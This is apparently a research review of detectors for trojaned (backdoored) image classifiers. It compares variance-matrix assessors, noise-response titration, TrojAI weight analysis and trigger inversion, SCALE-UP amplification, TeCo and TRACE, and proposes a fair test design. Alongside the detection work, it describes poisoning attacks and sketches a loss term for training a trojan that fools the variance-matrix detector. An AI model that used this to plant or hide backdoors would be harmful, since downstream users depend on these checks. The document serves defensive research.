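In his conclusion, Liao acknowledges that the assessors need more validation on other designs and datasets, and he proposes a larger collection of networks trained on bigger datasets such as ImageNet. Until someone shows that assessors transfer, a defender would have to train a new collection of networks for each design. The collection might not need to be large. In one of Liao's tests, the assessor was 77.5% accurate when trained on a tenth of the available networks, 87.0% with 30% of them and 88.0% with all of them. If the full set had 100 networks, as in the main experiment, 30 would have been almost as good. Many defenders could train 30 small CIFAR-10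 networks, but someone who downloads a large classifier because they can't afford to train one is unlikely to be able to train 30.

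## Has the method been tested on trojaned models, and what do rival detectors achieve?

No published study appears to have tested variance matrices on trojaned classifiers. Researchers have tested many other detectors on them, and two are similar enough to suggest how variance matrices might perform. One changes a single pixel at a time, and the other adds random noise to ordinary images.

### The missing test

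None of the 600 networks that Liao and colleagues trained had a trojan. Liao suggests future research on weather conditions, 3D rotation and larger collections of networks, among other things, but not on trojans. The closest topic he discusses, in his survey of earlier research, is watermarks that owners build into networks to prove that a copy is theirs. Some work just like trojans, because the network gives a prearranged answer to images containing a secret pattern. Liao describes attempts to remove such watermarks, but doesn't compute variance matrices for the watermarked networks.

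To run the test, a researcher could take the fault-free networks that Liao and colleagues published and train a trojaned version of each with the same published settings. This training would take most of the computation. Liao and colleagues trained most of their networks on data-centre processors but ran the assessor experiments on a laptop.

*One-pixel Signature* (2020) describes a detector with a similar structure. It changes one pixel of an image at a time and records, in a grid for each class, which value has the largest effect on the network's output. A second model, which plays the same role as the assessor, judges from these grids whether the network is clean or trojaned. Because a single pixel can be part of a patch trigger, the trigger's location might stand out in the grid for the target class. Brightness changes can't produce such a map because they alter the whole image at once.

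### Adding noise instead of changing brightness

Erichson and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-response Analysis for Rapid Detection of Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, came closer to the brightness test. They add a random number to every pixel of an ordinary image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and count how often the network is still highly confident. If γ is the confidence threshold and *m* the number of images, the score is

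*T*(σ) = (number of noisy images with confidence above γ) / *m*

They repeat this with increasing noise and plot the scores as a "titration curve", named after the chemist's method of adding a reagent in small steps until the solution changes.

Trojaned networks were more sensitive to noise than clean ones, and their responses also revealed the target class. The networks were ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with a 3×3-pixel patch as the trigger and 10% of the training images poisoned. The test took seconds, compared with hours for earlier detectors.

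This shows that a tester can detect a trojaned network by altering ordinary images in a fixed series of steps, without searching for the trigger. But noise can activate trigger units that brightness changes do not. Suppose a unit takes a 3×3 window, adds four of the pixel values, subtracts four others, ignores the centre and then subtracts 200. In a plain patch where every pixel is 100, the pixel values cancel at every brightness level, so the unit stays off. With noise of standard deviation 50, the sum of the eight pixel terms has a standard deviation of 50√8 ≈ 141, and it exceeds 200 about 8% of the time. A 3×3 filter fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 900 positions, so adding this noise to a completely plain image would activate the unit in about 70 of them.

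Noise creates new local patterns, some of which resemble the trigger, while a brightness change only strengthens or weakens patterns already in the image. The noise test's success is therefore weak evidence that the brightness test works. It is also weak evidence about filter triggers, because the trigger in the noise test was a small patch.

The two methods could be combined. Liao mentions Gaussian noise as a change that testers can apply in steps, so a variance matrix could compare 31 noise levels instead of 31 brightness levels. The matrix could also cover the convolutional layers, whereas the titration curve uses only the output. This version would be better supported by evidence than one using brightness or size, although nobody seems to have tried it.

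### What TrojAI found

The TrojAI programme provides the broadest evidence about which detectors work. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched it in 2019, and work began in 2020. In 2022, IARPA extended it to more kinds of AI and to trojan removal. Teams from universities and companies developed the detectors, and NIST and other organisations tested them.

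NIST published reference networks for the teams to learn from, ran the submitted detectors on separate networks that the teams couldn't see, and posted the results on a public leaderboard. Hiding the test networks makes it harder to tune a detector to them by trial and error, which is easy to do when researchers test a detector on their own collection.

The programme originally scored detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.69. If a detector gives a trojaned network a 1% chance of having a trojan, that adds 4.6 to the total before averaging. ROC-AUC, which replaced cross-entropy, depends only on how the detector ranks the networks, so a variance-matrix assessor could score well even if its probabilities were badly calibrated.

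Reese and colleagues divide the main detectors into two groups. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a network's weights without running the network on images. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that activates the trojan. They call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitive rounds", especially as the networks grew larger. Weight analysis was faster and worked best on small networks when the defender had reference networks. On large, complex architectures, the trojan's effect on the weights became too small to detect.

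Computing a variance matrix requires running the network but not searching for a trigger, so the method belongs to neither group. Like weight analysis, it may work less well on large networks. If a trojan uses 20 units regardless of layer size, their share of the layer's mean activation falls from 1% with 2,000 units to 0.1% with 20,000.

Reese and colleagues also found that methods developed for one domain, such as images, often fail in another, such as language, without considerable extra work.

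### Reading the weights

One method in the TrojAI report applies linear analysis to the weights. In its simplest form, this means training a linear classifier, which multiplies each weight *w_i* by a coefficient *c_i* and adds up the results:

score = *b* + Σ_i *c_i* *w_i*

The constant *b* and the coefficients come from a collection of networks already labelled clean or trojaned. The defender needs no images and can compute the score almost instantly.

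Training a detector on weights is difficult because even small networks have many of them. In a study of MNIST digits, Hossain and Oates trained a detector on 400 networks and tested it on 50. Each network has about 281,000 weights and constants, so a linear classifier would have to choose roughly 700 coefficients for every training network. Many choices would fit the training networks perfectly, and most would fail on new ones. Researchers therefore have to select or compress the weights first. Hossain and Oates did this with matrix factorisation, which expresses large tables of weights through a few shared patterns. By comparison, the brightness and size matrices together give only 160 statistics.

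The order of a layer's units is another problem for a linear classifier. The first layer of these digit networks has 16 filters, which can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. If the next layer's weights are rearranged to match, the network behaves the same, but the classifier receives its inputs in a different order. This probably matters less if all the networks started from the same pretrained weights, since their units would mostly have kept their original order. The variance matrix avoids the problem because the maximum and mean of a layer don't depend on the order of its units. This could be an advantage when the defender doesn't know what weights the network started from.

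Hossain and Oates later applied a similar approach to activations in TEN-GUARD. They used two methods that find shared patterns in tables with more than two dimensions, then trained a classifier on the results. They aimed to compare networks with different architectures and triggers. TEN-GUARD is closer to the variance-matrix method than the weight-based methods are, but it uses the activations themselves rather than how they change with image brightness or size.

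### Reconstructing the trigger

For patch triggers, a typical inversion method considers each class *c* in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every image to that class. The patch consists of a pattern *t* and a mask *q*, which is 1 where the pattern covers the image and 0 elsewhere. The method adjusts both to minimise

Σ_k loss( *F*((1 − *q*)*x_k* + *qt*), *c* ) + λ‖*q*‖₁

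Here *F* is the network and *x_k* is a clean image. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered images to class *c*. The second penalises large patches, and λ sets the balance between the two. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that class is probably the target of a trojan.

A ten-class network requires ten searches, one for each possible target class. If the trojan might work only on images from one source class, the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes, which means 90 searches for ten classes and 999,000 for 1,000. Computing the variance matrices takes the same number of passes through the network regardless of the number of classes, so for large classifiers it could take much less computation than the searches.

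The penalty on size would rule out filter triggers, so searching for them requires a different formula. A defender who searches for triggers therefore has to decide in advance which kinds to look for. Variance matrices don't require this choice, although they may be better at detecting some triggers than others.

Trigger inversion can also find a working trigger in a network that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans" and attribute them to misleading shortcuts in the training data. For example, a network that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Finding such a shortcut is useful because an attacker could exploit it, but in a test of trojan detection it counts as a false alarm.

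A successful search at least lets the defender put the reconstructed patch on new images and check whether the network's predictions change. An unusual variance matrix can't be checked this way, because it doesn't show which input would activate the trojan.

### A detector built to resist evasion

*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) looks for trojans in a network's latent representations, the lists of activations that its inner layers produce. Earlier detectors cluster these lists or measure the distances between them. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows about such a detector can easily defeat it. Their method doesn't need any images because it reconstructs representations for each class from the network itself. It then measures how strongly these representations dominate the network's output.

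Their criticism applies to variance matrices too, since each entry is a kind of distance between activations at two settings. An attacker could compute the entries δ\*(*i*, *j*) for a clean network and then train the trojaned one to minimise

classification loss + λ Σ_{i>j} [δ(*i*, *j*) − δ\*(*i*, *j*)]²

The added term pulls the trojaned network's matrix towards the clean one. Ordinary training methods can minimize this term because small changes to the weights normally cause small changes in the matrix entries. The attack would take more computation, but the attacker could limit this by using a small batch of images and only a few brightness levels at each step.

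The table compares the main approaches.

| Approach | What the defender needs | Results on trojaned networks |
|---|---|---|
| Noise response | Ordinary images | Distinguished patch-trojaned ResNets from clean ones in seconds |
| Weight analysis | Labelled reference networks | Best on small networks, much weaker on large ones |
| Trigger inversion | Usually clean images, and time for the search | Arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI |
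| BARBIE | The network's weights, no images | Designed to withstand attackers who try to evade it |
| Variance matrices | Ordinary images and labelled reference networks | None published |

### Designing a fair test

A fair test would pair each trojaned network with a clean one that has the same architecture, training images, number of epochs, batch size and augmentation. Matching augmentation is especially important because it strongly affects the matrices. If the clean networks had trained on a wider range of brightness levels, an assessor could score well by recognising the augmentation rather than the trojan.

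Poisoning adds the trigger to some training images and gives them the wrong label. Either change could affect the matrices without creating a trojan, so the test should include networks trained with only one of them.

| Group | Trigger on some images | Those images labelled as the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | No |
| Trigger only | Yes | No |
| Wrong labels only | No | Yes |
| Trojaned | Yes | Yes |

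If the assessor flagged the "wrong labels only" group as often as the trojaned one, it would be detecting bad labels. All four groups should have the same number of extra images.

The test should also cover both orders of poisoning and augmentation, because the trojan might respond differently to brightness in each case. If the researcher adds a white patch (pixel value 255) and then dims the image to 0.7 of its brightness, the patch drops to about 179, and the network learns to recognise dimmer triggers. Adding the patch last keeps it pure white.

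The test networks should include triggers and architectures that the assessor did not see in training. *One-pixel Signature* calls the training triggers "vaccines" and the test triggers "viruses". For example, an assessor could be trained on patch triggers and tested on filter triggers. NIST's traffic-sign collection would be useful for testing on unseen architectures because it covers more than 20, with an average of about 50 networks each. A network and its matched counterpart should always be in the same set, whether training or test.

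Some of the trojaned networks should be trained on adversarial images. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* reports that existing detectors struggle with trojaned classifiers trained this way. Liao and colleagues' collection already includes some adversarially trained clean networks, so if no trojaned networks were trained this way, the assessor might learn to treat adversarial training as a sign that a network is clean.

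Robust accuracy is the obvious baseline, and variance matrices should clearly beat it to justify the extra work. The comparison should also include the noise test and a weight classifier on the same networks, because the noise test is quick and the weight classifier needs the same kind of labelled collection as the assessor.

The test would need many networks. With 25 trojaned and 25 clean ones, a detector that guesses at random has a 95% chance of a ROC-AUC between about 0.34 and 0.66. With 200 of each, the range narrows to about 0.44 to 0.56. The researcher should also choose the main statistics in advance, because about eight of the 160 would appear significant at the usual 5% level even if none were related to trojans.

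Finally, the researcher should repeat the test with trojans trained to imitate a clean matrix. A method that fails this part could still catch attackers who don't know anyone uses it.

### How many flagged networks would have trojans?

Suppose variance matrices detected 90% of trojaned networks in such a test, with a false positive rate of 10%. If half of all networks had trojans, as in many test collections, 90% of the flagged networks would be trojaned.

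Now suppose only 1% of downloadable networks have trojans. Of 1,000 networks, 10 are trojaned and the detector flags nine of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 clean ones. Only nine of the 108 flagged networks, or about 8%, are actually trojaned. In general, if π is the share of networks with trojans, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, the share of flagged networks that are trojaned is

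π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*)

For half the flagged networks to be trojaned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Showing that a detector has a rate this low requires testing it on many clean networks. Even zero false alarms on 300 of them would give only 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

A negative result would be more informative. The detector would pass 892 networks, and only one would have a trojan, so passing would lower a network's risk from 1% to about 0.1%.

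The defender could therefore screen with variance matrices and run trigger inversion only on the 108 flagged networks. If trigger inversion had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about eight of the nine trojaned networks and ten of the 99 clean ones. About 45% of the networks flagged twice would then be trojaned. The real figure could well be lower, because a natural weakness in a clean network might cause both detectors to flag it.

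## What do brightness and scaling reveal when the trigger is in the image?

Several input-level detectors alter each image and check how the network's prediction changes. The best known treats an unusually stable prediction as a warning sign. An assessor, by contrast, looks for irregular change in variance matrices.

### Amplifying the pixels

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply the pixel values of a suspect image by large factors. They call this "scaling", but it is pixel amplification and leaves the size of everything in the image unchanged. Their detector works in four steps:

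1. Record the class the network gives the original image.
2. Make copies with pixel values 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 times as high, cutting off anything above the maximum of 255.
3. Classify the copies and calculate the share that get the same class as the original.
4. Flag the image if this share is above a chosen threshold.

If the network classifies a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit" in the original and all five copies, the image's score is 1. If it still classifies an ordinary photograph of a dog as "dog" only at a factor of 3, the score is 0.2. The detector needs only the predicted classes, so it works on a network the defender can query but not inspect. It adds about 5% to the running time if the network processes the copies together.

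These factors are far outside the range of 0.7 to 1.3 used for variance matrices. A factor of 3 turns every pixel value above 85 into 255, and a factor of 11 does this to every value above 23.

The idea came from Guo and colleagues' comparison of clean and trojaned networks on CIFAR-10. In a clean network, average confidence in the original class fell as images were amplified, with or without a trigger. In trojaned networks, it fell for clean images but stayed fairly constant for triggered ones. This held for both a 4×4 patch and ISSBA, an attack that adds a different faint pattern to each image.

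### The theoretical argument

Guo and colleagues support this observation with a theorem about a simpler kind of classifier, kernel regression, in which every training image votes for its own label and nearby images count for more. The score for the target class *t* is

φ_t(*x*) = Σ_{images labelled *t*} K(*x*, *x_i*) / Σ_{all images} K(*x*, *x_i*), where K(*x*, *x_i*) = exp(−2γ‖*x* − *x_i*‖²)

and γ sets how quickly an image's vote weakens with distance. The proof compares the distances from an amplified triggered image to the poisoned training images and to the clean ones. If the poisoned images are closer on average and as numerous as the clean ones, they hold at least half the votes and the target class wins.

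The proof assumes that certain differences between the trigger and the pixels it replaces average out to zero. If a trigger pixel of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, replaces a clean pixel of 0.3, tripling it gives 2.4, which is closer to 0.8 than to 0.3, as the argument requires. But if the trigger pixel is 0.3 and the clean one 0.8, tripling gives 0.9, which is closer to the clean value. The argument therefore suits bright triggers better than dark grey ones. It also leaves out the cut-off at the maximum pixel value, and it requires nearly half the training images to be poisoned, whereas the experiments poisoned 5% to 10%.

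### Results and re-tests

In the original tests, SCALE-UP had an average ROC-AUC of 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.905 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Some classes are more stable than others, and correcting for this with 100 clean images per class raised the averages only to 0.933 and 0.909. Replacing amplification with random noise lowered the CIFAR-10 average to 0.724. The noise version did no better than guessing against ISSBA and against WaNet, which warps the image slightly.

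Later studies mostly found lower scores. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao et al., 2024) used the method to find poisoned images in a training set. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng et al., 2024) used it on incoming images, as the method's designers intended. The table compares the ROC-AUCs on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Guo and colleagues | Pal and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.971 | 0.832 | 0.962 |
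| Faint image-specific pattern (ISSBA) | 0.945 | not tested | 0.942 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 0.918 | 0.726 | 0.672 |
| Blended pattern | not tested | 0.503 | 0.644 |

SCALE-UP did worst on the blended trigger, which its designers had not tested. Its performance also seems to depend on the network and the training data. *DetectViT* (2026) reports ROC-AUCs of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66 for SCALE-UP on vision transformers. In the last of these tests, it caught 92% of the triggered images but also flagged 65% of the clean ones. *RPP* (2026) examined training sets in which some classes have far more images than others. With balanced classes, SCALE-UP caught every image with a patch trigger and flagged 19% of clean images. With an imbalance of 200 to 1, it caught 67% of the triggered images and flagged 54% of the clean ones.

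Guo and colleagues warn that the method can fail on simple tasks such as MNIST digits and traffic signs, perhaps because the network fits clean images so closely that its predictions on them are stable too. They also trained a trojaned network to give amplified triggered images their correct class, which reduced the ROC-AUC to 0.467. However, adding a little random noise stopped this trojan from working on many images, so a defender could counter it.

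### When amplification erases the trigger

Amplification can erase the trigger it is supposed to reveal. A white patch keeps its value of 255, but it disappears as its surroundings also turn white. Pal and colleagues show an image in which a blended trigger has practically vanished at a factor of 7. The prediction then changes, and the detector classifies the image as clean. The detector makes the opposite error on clean images of dark objects, because a dark object keeps its shape even at high factors and the network continues to recognise it.

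To preserve the trigger, Pal and colleagues subtract a small constant from the pixel values before amplifying them and apply a mask that keeps only the part of the image where the trigger acts. Their algorithm finds the mask by alternating between estimating which training images are poisoned and adjusting the mask to keep the predictions for those images stable under amplification. This raised the average ROC-AUC over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 0.656 to 0.894, but the method reached only 0.575 against DFST, an attack that works through the network's deeper features.

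Hou and colleagues avoid the limit on pixel values by amplifying numbers inside the network. Batch normalisation turns an incoming signal *a* into

*b* = γ(*a* − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, ε is a tiny constant and training sets γ and β. (This γ is unrelated to the one in the kernel formula.) Multiplying γ and β by 1.5 makes the output 1.5 times as large, with no upper limit to cut it off.

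The defender starts at the last layer and amplifies more and more layers until the network misclassifies over 60% of a small set of clean images. From that point, the defender makes five versions of the network, each with one more amplified layer than the one before. If their average confidence in the original class exceeds 0.9, the detector flags the image. The ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.998 for the blended trigger and 0.984 for the warp. Class imbalance also weakens this method. In the *RPP* tests with patch triggers, the share of triggered images it caught fell from 99% to 52%, and its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 18%.

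Hou and colleagues also give a proof that assumes each class's activations follow a bell curve. They argue that the target class must have the widest curve because it includes triggered images of every kind. Very large activations are therefore classified as the target class. Suppose an ordinary class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while the target class has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An activation of 2 is about three times as likely under the ordinary class. If amplification triples it to 6, it becomes about 17 times as likely under the target class.

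This argument predicts that amplification pushes clean images towards the target class, so the trojan would leave a trace even on images without a trigger. Clean images already in the target class should therefore keep their label, but in the experiments their confidence mostly fell too. Hou and colleagues were surprised to find that they tended to move to classes that are harder to learn. The bell-curve model is therefore at best a rough description of real networks.

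### Stable under some changes and fragile under others

How stable a network's response to a triggered image is depends on which change the defender makes. Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, found that transformations changed a network's internal features more for triggered images than for clean ones. SCALE-UP looks for the opposite, but the two results are compatible because they concern different transformations, and because features can change considerably while the predicted class stays the same.

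*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces TeCo, a detector based on this unevenness. TeCo applies 15 standard kinds of corruption to an image, including noise, blur and brightness changes, at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level that changes the predicted class, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of these levels. With four kinds of corruption, a clean image might have recorded levels of 3, 3, 4 and 4, which give a score of 0.5, while a triggered image might have 1, 6, 6 and 1, which give 2.5.

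TeCo's ROC-AUC averaged 0.943 across five datasets and seven attacks. Liu and colleagues also trained trojans to evade TeCo and concluded that evasion weakens the attack. This held for patch triggers, but less so for the image-specific pattern. In one version of the image-specific attack, TeCo's ROC-AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.591, while the attack success rate fell only from 97% to 92% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%.

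The stability of triggered images under amplification also depends on the attacker's goal. *FLARE* (2024) tested attacks that send each class to a different target and attacks that have no fixed target. In both cases, triggered images were about as sensitive to amplification as clean ones. The usual stability therefore seems to come from a strong link between one trigger and one class.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, found stability and instability in the same kind of system. An object detector finds the objects in a picture and gives a confidence score for each. Some trojans make it report an object that isn't there, and others make it overlook a real one. The researchers' method, TRACE, uses a separate test for each:

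- **Background test.** TRACE faintly blends different scenes into the picture and calculates the variance of each object's confidence. Real objects depend partly on context, so their confidence varies. A trigger that creates a false object keeps nearly the same confidence in every scene, so low variance is suspicious.
- **Foreground test.** TRACE pastes a small picture of an easily recognised object, such as a stop sign, at many places in the image. Near a trigger that hides objects, the detector's confidence in the stop sign drops sharply. It recovers when the sign covers the trigger, so high variance is suspicious.

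The final score rises with the foreground variance and falls with the background variance. TRACE had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.90, while SCALE-UP performed close to chance on the same object detectors. Real stop signs can cause false alarms because they always look alike, which makes them very stable too. TRACE removes these false alarms by comparing suspicious objects with reference pictures of their class.

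The background test resembles a variance matrix at CONF, except that TRACE calculates the variance for one object in one image and each matrix entry combines many images. TRACE also shows that the sign of the effect can depend on what the trojan does.

The text-to-image detector in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) amplifies or weakens the connections through which the prompt influences the picture and measures how the system's response shifts. It then calculates the shift's distance from the centre of a region learned from clean prompts and flags the prompt if the shift falls outside that region, so a deviation in any direction can be flagged.

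### Triggers that fail when the image changes

Resizing can stop a trigger from working. If a 3×3 patch is in the corner of a 32×32 image, enlarging the image by a factor of 1.3 pushes the patch out of the frame. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) proposes flipping or resizing every image before classification as a defence, since a trigger with a fixed position and appearance may then no longer activate the trojan. Le and colleagues point out that alterations that damage the trigger lower the accuracy of detectors such as STRIP, which look for stable predictions.

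Attackers can easily make a trigger less fragile by randomly transforming the poisoned images during training, as *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* also describes. The network then learns to recognise the trigger in many positions and sizes. This may help a detector that relies on stable predictions, but one that relies on fragile triggers may fail.

In some attacks, the transformation itself is the trigger. In *BATT* (2022), the attacker rotates or shifts the whole image by a particular amount. The other training images are randomly transformed, so the network learns to respond to that amount and not to rotation in general.

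For such a trojan, clean and triggered images are no longer clearly distinct, because a tester who rotates ordinary images to fill a variance matrix may include the trigger angle without knowing it. The network would then give the target class at that angle, which could produce a cross in the matrix. An attacker could presumably use a particular brightness or size as the trigger in the same way. The cross might not appear at CONF, which does not register a change of class, but it could still appear in the convolutional layers. The tester could also look for a setting at which many images suddenly get the same class.

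### Two different comparisons

Changing brightness or size doesn't create most triggers, so the tester's images stay clean. In that case, we can infer little about the variance matrix from the stability that SCALE-UP detects, because the two methods make different comparisons. The table summarises Guo and colleagues' results on how amplification affected confidence.

| Network | Clean images | Triggered images |
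|---|---|---|
| Clean | Falls | Falls |
| Trojaned | Falls | Stays fairly constant |

SCALE-UP compares clean and triggered images in one trojaned network. An assessor compares clean images across clean and trojaned networks, and confidence falls in both.

Suppose a network's output for the correct class exceeds its output for the target class by 2 at normal brightness and by 1 after brightening. With only these two classes, its confidence in the correct class falls from 0.88 to 0.73. A trigger that adds 10 to the target's output puts the target ahead by 8 and then by 9, so the network's confidence in the target is above 0.999 both times. The trojan therefore keeps confidence on triggered images nearly constant, but it has no effect on the matrix if the units that detect the trigger stay at zero on clean images.

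Suppose that brightening clean images activates those units slightly and adds 1 to the target's output. The correct class loses its lead, and the confidence falls to 0.5 instead of 0.73. The same trojan then makes triggered images more stable and clean images less stable.

Input-level studies also contain some evidence about clean images. Guo and colleagues cite earlier findings that trojans with whole-image triggers, such as WaNet and ISSBA, can make CIFAR-10 networks sensitive to noisy or unfamiliar images. This suggests that these networks would have larger matrix entries.

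Hou and colleagues counted how often SCALE-UP wrongly flagged clean images in networks with eight different trojans. For every trojan, it flagged clean images of the target class more often than clean images of other classes. With a patch trigger, for example, the rates were 73% and 29%. Clean images of the target class were therefore unusually stable under amplification. However, the comparison includes no clean networks, and some classes are more stable than others even without a trojan, so the trojans may not explain the difference.

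A trojan could therefore raise the mean of a variance matrix, lower it or leave it unchanged, so an assessor should not treat only high values as suspicious. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because brightness factors of 0.7 to 1.3 are much milder than amplification by 3 to 11. Averaging over classes can hide the effect too. If a trojan halved the entries for only one class out of ten, the combined entries would fall by only about 4%, since √((9 + 0.25)/10) ≈ 0.96.

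A tester could avoid this dilution by computing a separate matrix for each predicted class and looking for one class that differs from the rest. But with only a few clean images per class, these matrices would be noisy.
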